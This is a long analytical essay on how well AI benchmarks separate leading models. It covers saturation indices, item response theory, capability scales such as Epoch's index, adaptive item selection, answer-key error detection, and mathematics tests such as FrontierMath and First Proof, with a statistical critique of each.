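HellaSwag declined because the models' scores converged. Its signal fell from 0.180 to 0.028, while its noise fell slightly. Minerva MATH 500 improved because its noise fell by more than four fifths. Its signal was already large among the smallest models, but it was of little use because their scores swung so much between checkpoints.

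Across the 29 individual benchmarks in these results, the rank correlation between the ratios at 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters is only about 0.5. The comparison groups contain different models, sometimes as few as eight, so some of the change in order is probably due to chance. Still, the order changes a good deal between these two sizes, even though a 32-billion-parameter model is much closer to a small model than to the best models of late 2026. A buyer should therefore measure spread on the models under consideration, or at least on models of similar strength.

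### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues do this by looking only at the top of the leaderboard. Their saturation index takes the gap between the first and the k-th model, usually the fifth, and divides it by its standard error:

R = (first score − k-th score)/standard error of that gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the first and the k-th model are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper classes saturation as very low when the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

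The standard error is the ordinary unpaired one, with a large change. In place of the number of questions n, the formula uses an effective number, which is the square root of n by default. For HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, this is about 32. The variances of the first and third scores are 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240, so:

standard error = √((0.218 + 0.240)/31.6) = 0.120

R = 0.08/0.120 = 0.67

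saturation index = exp(−0.44) = 0.64

This puts HLE-Diamond in the moderate category, near the border with high. If the calculation uses all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.021, R is 3.7 and the index is below 0.000001, which would make the benchmark almost completely unsaturated. The index changes so much because it depends exponentially on R², which is proportional to the effective number of questions. Raising that number from 32 to 1,000 multiplies R² by about 32 and lowers the index by a factor of several hundred thousand.

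The square root is a practical choice. The study's benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost whatever their scores. Grouped questions also justify some reduction in n, but the square root reduces it much further. For DROP's 9,622 questions, Miller's clustered standard error implies an effective sample size of roughly 1,000, while the square root is 98.

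The choice matters for other benchmarks too. The first two rows in this table use the top three models from October 2026, and the rest use the top five from the study, which are about a year older:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, in points | Index if effective number is 1 | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.99 | 0.64 | below 0.000001 |
| CritPt v2 | 40 | 11.0 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
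| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.98 | 0.55 | below 0.000001 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Akhtar and colleagues checked this on all 60 of their benchmarks by comparing the default index with three alternatives:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation of the benchmarks | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
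| Effective number of 1 instead of √n | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Effective number of n instead of √n | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is therefore fairly stable, but most of them change category. The paper reports that most of these move to a neighbouring category, though HLE-Diamond moves two categories, from moderate to very low. The index can help a buyer decide which of two tests is more saturated, but a label such as "moderate" is not very informative by itself.

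The full n would be right for a significance test, but it doesn't work with these category limits. If five models were equally good, luck alone would typically put the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart, because they are the luckiest and unluckiest of the five. The index would then be about 0.08, which is in the low category, even though the benchmark can't separate the models at all. MATH-500 has this problem in the last column of the first table. Its first and fifth models are 1.4 standard errors apart, which is no evidence of a difference, but its index of 0.14 falls in the range for low saturation.

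The default version has a milder form of the same fault. Akhtar and colleagues treat a gap below 1.96 standard errors as statistically indistinguishable, and an R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02. The low category runs from 0.01 to 0.3, so nearly all of it covers gaps they count as indistinguishable. For example, they describe Humanity's Last Exam, with an index of 0.22, as having strong discriminative power, but its R is only 1.23. The description is probably right, because the 11.4-point gap would easily exceed 1.96 standard errors with the full n, but the calculation they give doesn't support it.

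For choosing between top models, it is simpler to count how many pairs a benchmark separates. This is the second half of the discriminability score, with the fixed 2-point threshold replaced by 1.96 standard errors of the gap. The three pairs on HLE-Diamond have gaps of 4, 4 and 8 points. Treating the models' scores as independent gives a threshold of about 4.2 points, so only one of the three pairs counts. With a correlation of 0.5 between two models' item scores, the threshold falls to about 3 points and all three pairs count. This measure would also show when a test splits the models into two tied groups, a pattern that gives a high standard deviation.

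### The missing ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models score near the ceiling and are statistically alike. If the models are alike but score well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because future models may still get different scores on it. But their formula only measures how alike the scores are. They use the best observed score as an estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition.

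LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. For a given gap and number of questions, the index is slightly lower near 100%, because the standard error shrinks there. The index for the one-point gap on MATH-500 is 0.92 at the actual scores, but it would be more than 0.99 for the same gap around 50%.

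The problem is worst on very hard tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. If a test had 100 tasks, and the first model scored 12% and the fifth 5%, the index would be 0.73. That counts as high saturation, even though the best model solved more than twice as many tasks as the fifth and failed 88 of them. Such a test is too small to rank these models well, but better models could still score much higher on it.

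A buyer can retire a saturated test, but a stagnated one is worth keeping because a new model may score well above the others. In a slide summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which scores stayed close together until a new kind of model arrived.

Adding a ceiling term to the formula would be hard because the true ceiling is often unknown. It can be well below 100% if some answer keys are wrong or graders reject good answers. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject working solutions. Models stuck at 80% on such a benchmark might have room to improve or might have solved every solvable task. The easiest safeguard is to report the top score next to the index and check a sample of the questions that all the leading models miss.

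### What 60 benchmarks have in common

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited ones from the research literature. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and current leaderboards, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

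The total of 29 depends on using the square root of n as the effective number of questions. Using the full n would lower every benchmark's index, so it could lower the total but not raise it. But the finding that many popular tests no longer separate the best models is consistent with a recent decision by Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the benchmark was saturated. GPQA Diamond's top five scores in the study ranged from 87.7% to 82.9%, which already gave it an index of about 0.8.

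Age and size were the two properties most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age mattered in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to tests they see repeatedly. The data can't show this directly, because stronger models would also score close together at the top of an old test without any tuning.

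Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but this correlation is partly built into the measure, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If each top model scores exactly the same on a 100-question test as on a 10,000-question test, the larger test has ten times the R² and therefore a lower index. The advice to build larger tests is still sound. The version of the index with an effective number of 1, which ignores size, would give a fairer test of whether top models' scores are further apart on larger benchmarks.

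Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the leading models after years of use. This is encouraging for tests such as HLE-Diamond, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the study can't fully separate the effects of age and authorship. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones because they were newer, at 33 months old on average against 49. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

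The study also found no difference between public and private tests, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to support Akhtar and Reuel's decision to list the protective effect of private test sets among the myths the study refutes. If saturation were unrelated to whether a test is private, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the 29 saturated benchmarks was private. So even if all four private tests had been unsaturated, a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would not have reached the usual 5% threshold, and the study can't rule out that keeping tests private has a large benefit.

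Private tests are meant to prevent gaming, which is why Artificial Analysis said it gave more weight to held-out test sets in September. A private test will still saturate once several models can complete all its tasks, because hiding the questions doesn't stop models from getting better at the subject. A buyer should prefer private tests because their scores are more trustworthy, but should still check whether those scores are spread out.

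### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark measures a well-defined skill properly and the top models all score near its ceiling, they have probably mastered the skill. A company that needs only that skill can then choose among the leaders by price or speed. The test is still useful for checking cheaper models. One that scored 85% on MATH-500 would be clearly behind the leaders at 98% or 99%, even though the test can't rank the leaders.

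This depends on the test being sound, and many aren't. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions. MATH-500 is contaminated, so some of its near-perfect scores may reflect memorized answers, and a buyer with new mathematics problems might see lower accuracy and larger differences between models. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated, flawed benchmark the worst case, because it makes an open question about a model's ability look settled. Before treating the leaders as interchangeable, a buyer should test them on a small set of fresh problems from the intended work. A small set won't detect gaps of a few points, but it can show whether accuracy falls sharply on questions the models haven't seen.

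## How question difficulty decides which models a benchmark can separate

Whether a benchmark spreads the top models apart depends largely on how hard its questions are for them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, describes this one question at a time. It places models and questions on the same scale and assumes that a model's chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve:

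P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. When a = 2, a model succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 98% of the time if it is two units above.

Researchers estimate these numbers together from a table of which models answered which items correctly. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so one unit is one standard deviation among the models tested. It also gives the curve a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling below 100%.

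### How much one item reveals

An item helps to compare two models if a small difference in ability produces a large difference in their chances of success. That depends on the slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P). The randomness of a single answer has variance P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

With discrimination a = 2, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability has a probability of a correct answer of P = 0.5 and provides 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 unit of information. An item two units too easy has P = 0.982 and provides 4 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.07, so it takes about 14 of these items to provide as much information as one matched item. An item two units too hard also provides about 0.07, but this falls to about 0.004 if the model has a 25% chance of guessing the answer.

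| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information if a = 2 | Information if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) uses this standard error to compare benchmarks for robotics and similar tasks. A hundred items with a = 2 give a standard error of 0.10 if their difficulty matches the model's ability, and 0.38 if they are two units too easy.

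The same effect appears in ordinary scores. Suppose one model is 0.3 units stronger than another. On items matched to the weaker model, the stronger model would score 65% and the weaker 50%. On items two units easier, they would score 99.0% and 98.2%. The gap shrinks to about an eighteenth of its size, while random error shrinks only to about a quarter.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most informative items in real safety tests had high discrimination and a difficulty close to the median model's ability. A buyer choosing between frontier models needs harder items, because many that work well on a general leaderboard will be too easy to separate those models.

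### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Outsiders rarely have results for individual items, but they can fit a similar curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index from Epoch AI that put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

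expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope shows how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, the visual puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points. The first two rows below are Epoch's, and the last two apply the formula to Fable and Astra:

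| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 (Fable 5.1) | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| 166 (Astra) | 83.9% | 98.7% |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 by 47 points, while WeirdML separates them by only 20. But WeirdML separates Fable and Astra more, with an expected gap of 2.3 points compared with 0.7 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is better for comparing models near its difficulty but worse for models well past it.

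A benchmark's slope depends partly on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose one test has 1,000 items with a = 2, all at difficulty 0, while another spreads the same number evenly from −3 to 3. Their standard errors for models of different ability would be:

| Model's ability | All items at difficulty 0 | Items spread from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
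| 3 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The concentrated test is nearly twice as precise at its centre, but at an ability of 3 its error is four times the other test's. A buyer who wants to compare this month's leaders should prefer items concentrated at those models' level. Someone who wants to follow progress for several years needs the wider range and has to either accept more noise at each point or use more items.

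### Linking models that took different tests

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still compare all the models because many had been scored on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. If one model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, then Y must be about 10 points harder than X. A second model that scores 73% on X is about 10 points above X's difficulty. A third that scores 50% on Y is at Y's difficulty, which is also about 10 points above X's. The second and third models are therefore about equally capable, although they were never scored on the same benchmark.

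The real calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it doesn't depend on a single shared model. It works less well when the shared models are all on the flat part of a curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for each test's range, fall between 10% and 90%.

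Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fixing them at 100 and 200 instead would make every gap five times as large and leave the order unchanged. These two models have no error range because their values are fixed, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. If the ranges for newer models are about as wide, Astra's two-point lead over Fable is weak evidence that Astra is more capable.

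Changing the benchmarks matters more than changing the reference models. Epoch fits all its data together, so a new benchmark can shift a model's value even if that model has no new results. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the method uses only total scores and treats the halves as separate evidence. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* refits the index with more benchmarks, leaves out eight that are easy for people, and treats each effort level as a separate model. Its values differ from Epoch's even though both use the same two reference points.

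Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how much such a scale depends on a few benchmarks. Zhu built a capability scale from 64 benchmarks, using ten of them to link older models with newer ones, and then removed six of those ten, which showed signs consistent with contamination. The removal changed the distances between models far more than their order, which stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.998 across 496 models). Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast prices fall at constant capability, and when capability estimates were treated as exact, the removal lowered the estimated yearly fall from about 59% to 32%.

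Even the order of the top models is less secure than a correlation of 0.998 suggests. With 496 models, that correlation still allows a typical shift of about nine places. A buyer comparing the first three models needs to know whether they keep their order with a different set of benchmarks, and a correlation across the whole list can't show that.

### What the curves show for the strongest models

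Zhu also had question-level results for five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, the factual test SimpleQA Verified, a mock mathematics competition and a set of chess puzzles. On all five, information peaked below the 90th percentile of capability among the models tested, so it was falling for the top tenth. Zhu concludes that each benchmark was least informative about the strongest models tested on it.

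The evidence for this is thin. Each benchmark had question-level results for only 10 to 30 models, and the mathematics competition had just 11 usable questions. Models' estimated abilities on the chess puzzles had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the main capability scale, so the strongest chess models were mostly not the strongest overall. A benchmark with a peak below the 90th percentile could also still be even less informative about very weak models. But the results are in the direction the theory predicts when models improve and the questions stay the same.

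Zhu found the opposite on the combined scale. The median standard error fell from 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 among the strongest fifth, because testers run the leading models on more benchmarks. Combining several benchmarks can therefore make up for the limited information from each. However, Zhu's scale treats a score near 100% as being as informative as one near 50%. This leaves out the loss of information near the ceiling, so the scale probably understates the errors for the strongest models.

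### Choosing items to fit the model

A tester can choose each question based on a model's earlier answers instead of giving every model the same set. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from computerised exams for students. The researchers first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question on six benchmarks. To test a new model, a program asks a question, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

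They checked how well the result predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The table gives the average error, in places:

| Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Choosing which items to use helps most when the test is short. With 500 items, nearly all the remaining improvement comes from estimating ability, which gives less weight to items that separate models poorly. Choosing items still made the results steadier at every test size, roughly halving the fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints even with 500 items.

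These tests used models of up to 65 billion parameters at different stages of training. Frontier models pose a particular problem for the method because the program can't estimate the difficulty of items that none of the 102 original models solved, and all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches these items, and the program then has no basis for choosing the next question. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from newer models. Even then, the program can only choose from the benchmark's questions, and if all of them are too easy, a better choice won't separate the strongest models.

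A tester can also use item estimates to shorten a benchmark for all models. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) uses a version of item response theory that measures more than one ability. It covers 100 models' answers to over 34,000 questions from 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks. It estimates which ability each question depends on, so it can find groups of questions that don't belong with the others. For example, HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, but its questions about copyrighted text had little connection with the rest of the safety questions.

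Keeping only the 10% of questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, across a mix of difficulties, gave nearly the same results as the full set, and keeping 50% was often even closer. But Ai2 drew these questions from the same 16 benchmarks it had used to fit BenchMIRT, and all the models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Every frontier model may now solve a question that separated those older models. A plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on questions left out of the analysis, so a buyer who only wants a ranking may gain nothing from the more complex method.

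### Dropping questions that every leading model solves

Artificial Analysis used a much simpler rule for CritPt v2. It dropped the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, leaving a hard subset of 40. If Astra and Opus 5.5 would both have solved the dropped problems, removing them widened Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 from about six points to 11.

The wider gap on the hard subset is hardly any better as evidence. With one run per problem and no pairing, Astra's lead is 1.05 standard errors on the hard subset and would be 0.95 on the full set. Only problems on which the models disagree separate them, and removing problems that both solve leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. Removing the easy problems mainly saves the tester money. Spending that money on 30 new problems as hard as the remaining 40 would cut the standard error by about a quarter. For AA-Omniscience,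 the firm both removed saturated questions and added new ones, which can make the benchmark more informative as well as save money.

Choosing questions based on particular models' results can make later comparisons with those models unfair, depending on the selection rule. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 questions, and both solve 450 of the same ones. If a tester keeps only the 400 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, even though they did equally well on the full set. If the tester instead drops only the 450 that both solved, each solves 150 of the remaining 550, and they stay tied. CritPt v2 applies the second rule to seven models, dropping only the questions that all seven solved. This removes the same number of correct answers from each model, so it can't change their order.

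Removing the questions that A and B both solved can, however, favour a model outside that group. Suppose a third model, C, also solves 600 of the 1,000 questions, but only 380 of the 450 that A and B both solved. C then solves 220 of the remaining 550 (40%), while A and B each solve 150 (27%). C scores higher because the filter removed 70 questions that C failed and none that A or B failed.

This advantage is probably small for CritPt v2. The seven models solved each dropped problem in all 35 attempts, so another frontier model would be unlikely to miss many of them. If a new model missed three of the 30 dropped problems and solved 28 of the other 40, it would score 70% on the subset, the same as one of the original seven that also solved 28. On the full set, the new model would score 79% and the original one 83%. The bias is largest for weaker models, which would miss more of the dropped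 problems, so the subset understates how far behind they are.

Luck in the selection runs can also bias the scores. One chance failure in 35 attempts is enough to keep a problem in the subset, so scores from those same runs would make the seven models look slightly worse than they are. Testers can avoid this by rerunning every model after choosing the problems.

### Leaving the questions alone

For *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed all 330 questions and answers before testing any model, so no tested model influenced the choice of questions. Models had to predict or interpret the results of real materials research. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, GPT-6 Sol 51.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 47.3% and GLM-5.3 45.0%. However, only 177 of the questions produced different scores among the six models in the item analysis.

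All five models failed on the same 129 of the 330 problems. An overall score near 50% can therefore come from a mix of questions that are too easy and questions that are too hard, so it doesn't prove that a benchmark's questions suit the models. The unsolved problems still leave room for stronger models to score higher.

To check whether the 177 informative questions favoured stronger models, Chen and colleagues correlated the models' scores on each question with their scores on the rest of the test. The correlation was positive for 73% of the questions, with a median of 0.36. If the questions had nothing to do with ability, only about half the correlations would be positive, so this is encouraging for the test as a whole. But a correlation based on six models is too noisy to show whether any particular question is good or bad.

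Chen and colleagues also resampled the questions 10,000 times to compare the five models. Astra came first in 97% of the samples, which corresponds to a two-sided error rate of roughly 6%, so its lead over Sol wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. The two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the other three in 94% of the samples.

### When stronger models do worse

About a quarter of FrontierMat's informative questions had no positive correlation with the rest of the test. A clearly negative correlation means that stronger models are less likely to be marked correct on the question, and a common reason is a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel use this pattern to detect such errors. For each question, they fit one curve in which the strongest models approach 100% agreement with the key and another in which they approach 0%. If the second fits better, they flag the question.

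A test of the detector for faulty questions covered 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had either a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements by combining the opinions of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could make the detector look more accurate than it is.

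The detector also needs many models. For the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with a wrong key fell as the group of models shrank:

| Models in the group | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

The smaller groups still ranged from weak models to strong ones. The method depends on differences in ability, so it would probably work less well on seven frontier models of similar ability.

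Adaptive testing rarely picks questions that discriminate poorly between models, so it avoids many bad questions without identifying them. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions when the selection was adaptive and 0.75 when it was random.

A negative correlation can also come from a good question. Weak models may guess at random and sometimes be right, while stronger ones all choose the same plausible but wrong answer. Land and Bikel say that results alone can't distinguish this from a wrong answer key. This is a real possibility on FrontierMat, where models mostly fail by choosing plausible outcomes that the study didn't find. A tester should have an expert check each flagged question before removing it. Automatically deleting every flagged question would raise strong models' scores relative to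 weak ones, even where the strong models' shared answer was wrong.

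## Tests of mathematics, knowledge and long-form reasoning in late 2026

A benchmark separates models best when they solve about half of its questions, and mathematics tests have rarely stayed in that range for long. Two standard mathematics tests in 2025 were MATH-500 and the AIME, an American school competition. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it without a judge.

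MATH-500 and the AIME no longer separate the best models. By late 2025, the top five models on MATH-500 were within a point of each other, just below 100%. On the AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 98.1% in April 2026, followed by GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark with 96.9% each, a difference of less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam. According to Vals AI's *AIME*, the testing company no longer runs the exam on new models because scores have saturated. Scores on Olympiad problems, which require written proofs, have saturated too. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on the testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad.

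### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest several days. The model can run Python code while it works. It submits a small program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and earns credit only if the answer is correct. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, which is meant to be the hardest.

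In October 2025, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 with one attempt at each problem. When Epoch AI gave it 32 attempts at each, it solved 46% at least once. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50% no matter how many attempts it had. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

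Some of this rise may come from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the key is wrong, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old Tier 4 and Fable's 88% on the new one aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen much of it, so its models may have an unfair advantage. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 in Tier 4. The model scored higher on those problems than on the others in Tiers 1 to 3 (52% against 42%), but much lower in Tier 4 (25% against 55%). Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so the comparison neither clearly shows an advantage nor rules one out.

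Tier 4 was too small to rank the leaders reliably even before it saturated. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* describes a lead of about five problems out of the 41 that Epoch keeps private. In the case most favourable to Fable, it solved everything GPT-5.5 solved and five more. If the two models were equally good, each of those five disagreements would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Astra's 98% means it missed one problem and solved four more than Fable. Four disagreements would all favour the same model about 12% of the time. A model stronger than Astra could gain only one more problem.

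A buyer comparing models in June would have learned more from Tiers 1 to 3 than from Tier 4. Fable scored no higher on Tiers 1 to 3, although they are meant to be easier. Their 285 private problems are enough for a paired comparison to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points at Fable's level, while on Tier 4 the gap must be about 14 points. But Tiers 1 to 3 have little room left to separate stronger models, since a model 6 points above Fable would score 93%.

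### Proofs and open problems

A final answer can be right even when the argument behind it is wrong. Much research mathematics also consists of proving general statements, which have no short answer to check. First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, therefore has experts grade whole proofs. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training.

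In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems, each with a human solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers lost points, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they couldn't solve. On its own, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none and cost about $2,000.

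Ten problems are enough to show that Astra is ahead of the Kimi system, but too few to rank models of similar strength. For seven successes out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval is 40% to 89%. Astra was the only model that entered without a harness, so the round wasn't a direct comparison of the leading models. The referees' other marks may matter as much to a mathematician as the number of correct proofs. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

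Expert grading is slow, and some verdicts are uncertain. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system in the previous round solved six or seven of ten problems. The count was uncertain because the referees accepted proofs with small, fixable flaws, and some answers were borderline by that standard, according to Scientific American.

A computer can check a model's proof conclusively if the model writes it in Lean, a proof language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of this kind with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, so no model could recall a solution. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture within $300 and 72 hours.

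GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The four other models that Epoch tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Solving two such problems is a major achievement, but it is weak evidence about how the models rank. If Astra and Fable 5.1 were equally good, and only one of them solved each of two problems, the same model would solve both half the time. Epoch's further runs make it less likely that Astra just had a lucky attempt, because it disproved one of the conjectures in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. It also solved three more problems with larger budgets, though not on every attempt. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so repeating every problem for every model would be very expensive. The published scores date from September, and newer models may do better.

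A low score can also mean that a model found a proof but lacked the resources to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom accept in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

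They chose Lean over the method in another Epoch test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which each solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems don't have this form. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of that test's 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so nobody knows its highest possible score. In Lean, a model can earn credit for a false conjecture by disproving it.

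### Whether known answers can still order the leaders

No mathematics test with known answers currently gives a clear ranking of the leading models. Riemann-bench, a set of research problems from the data company Surge AI, comes closest to the right difficulty. In November 2026, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 83.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 81.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 80%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 76.8%. The models still miss about a fifth of the problems, but their scores are close. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests 125 graded attempts. Even if each attempt was at a different problem, the standard error of the gap between first and sixth place would be about 5 points, or 3.6 when comparing the models problem by problem, so the full 6.4-point spread could be noise.

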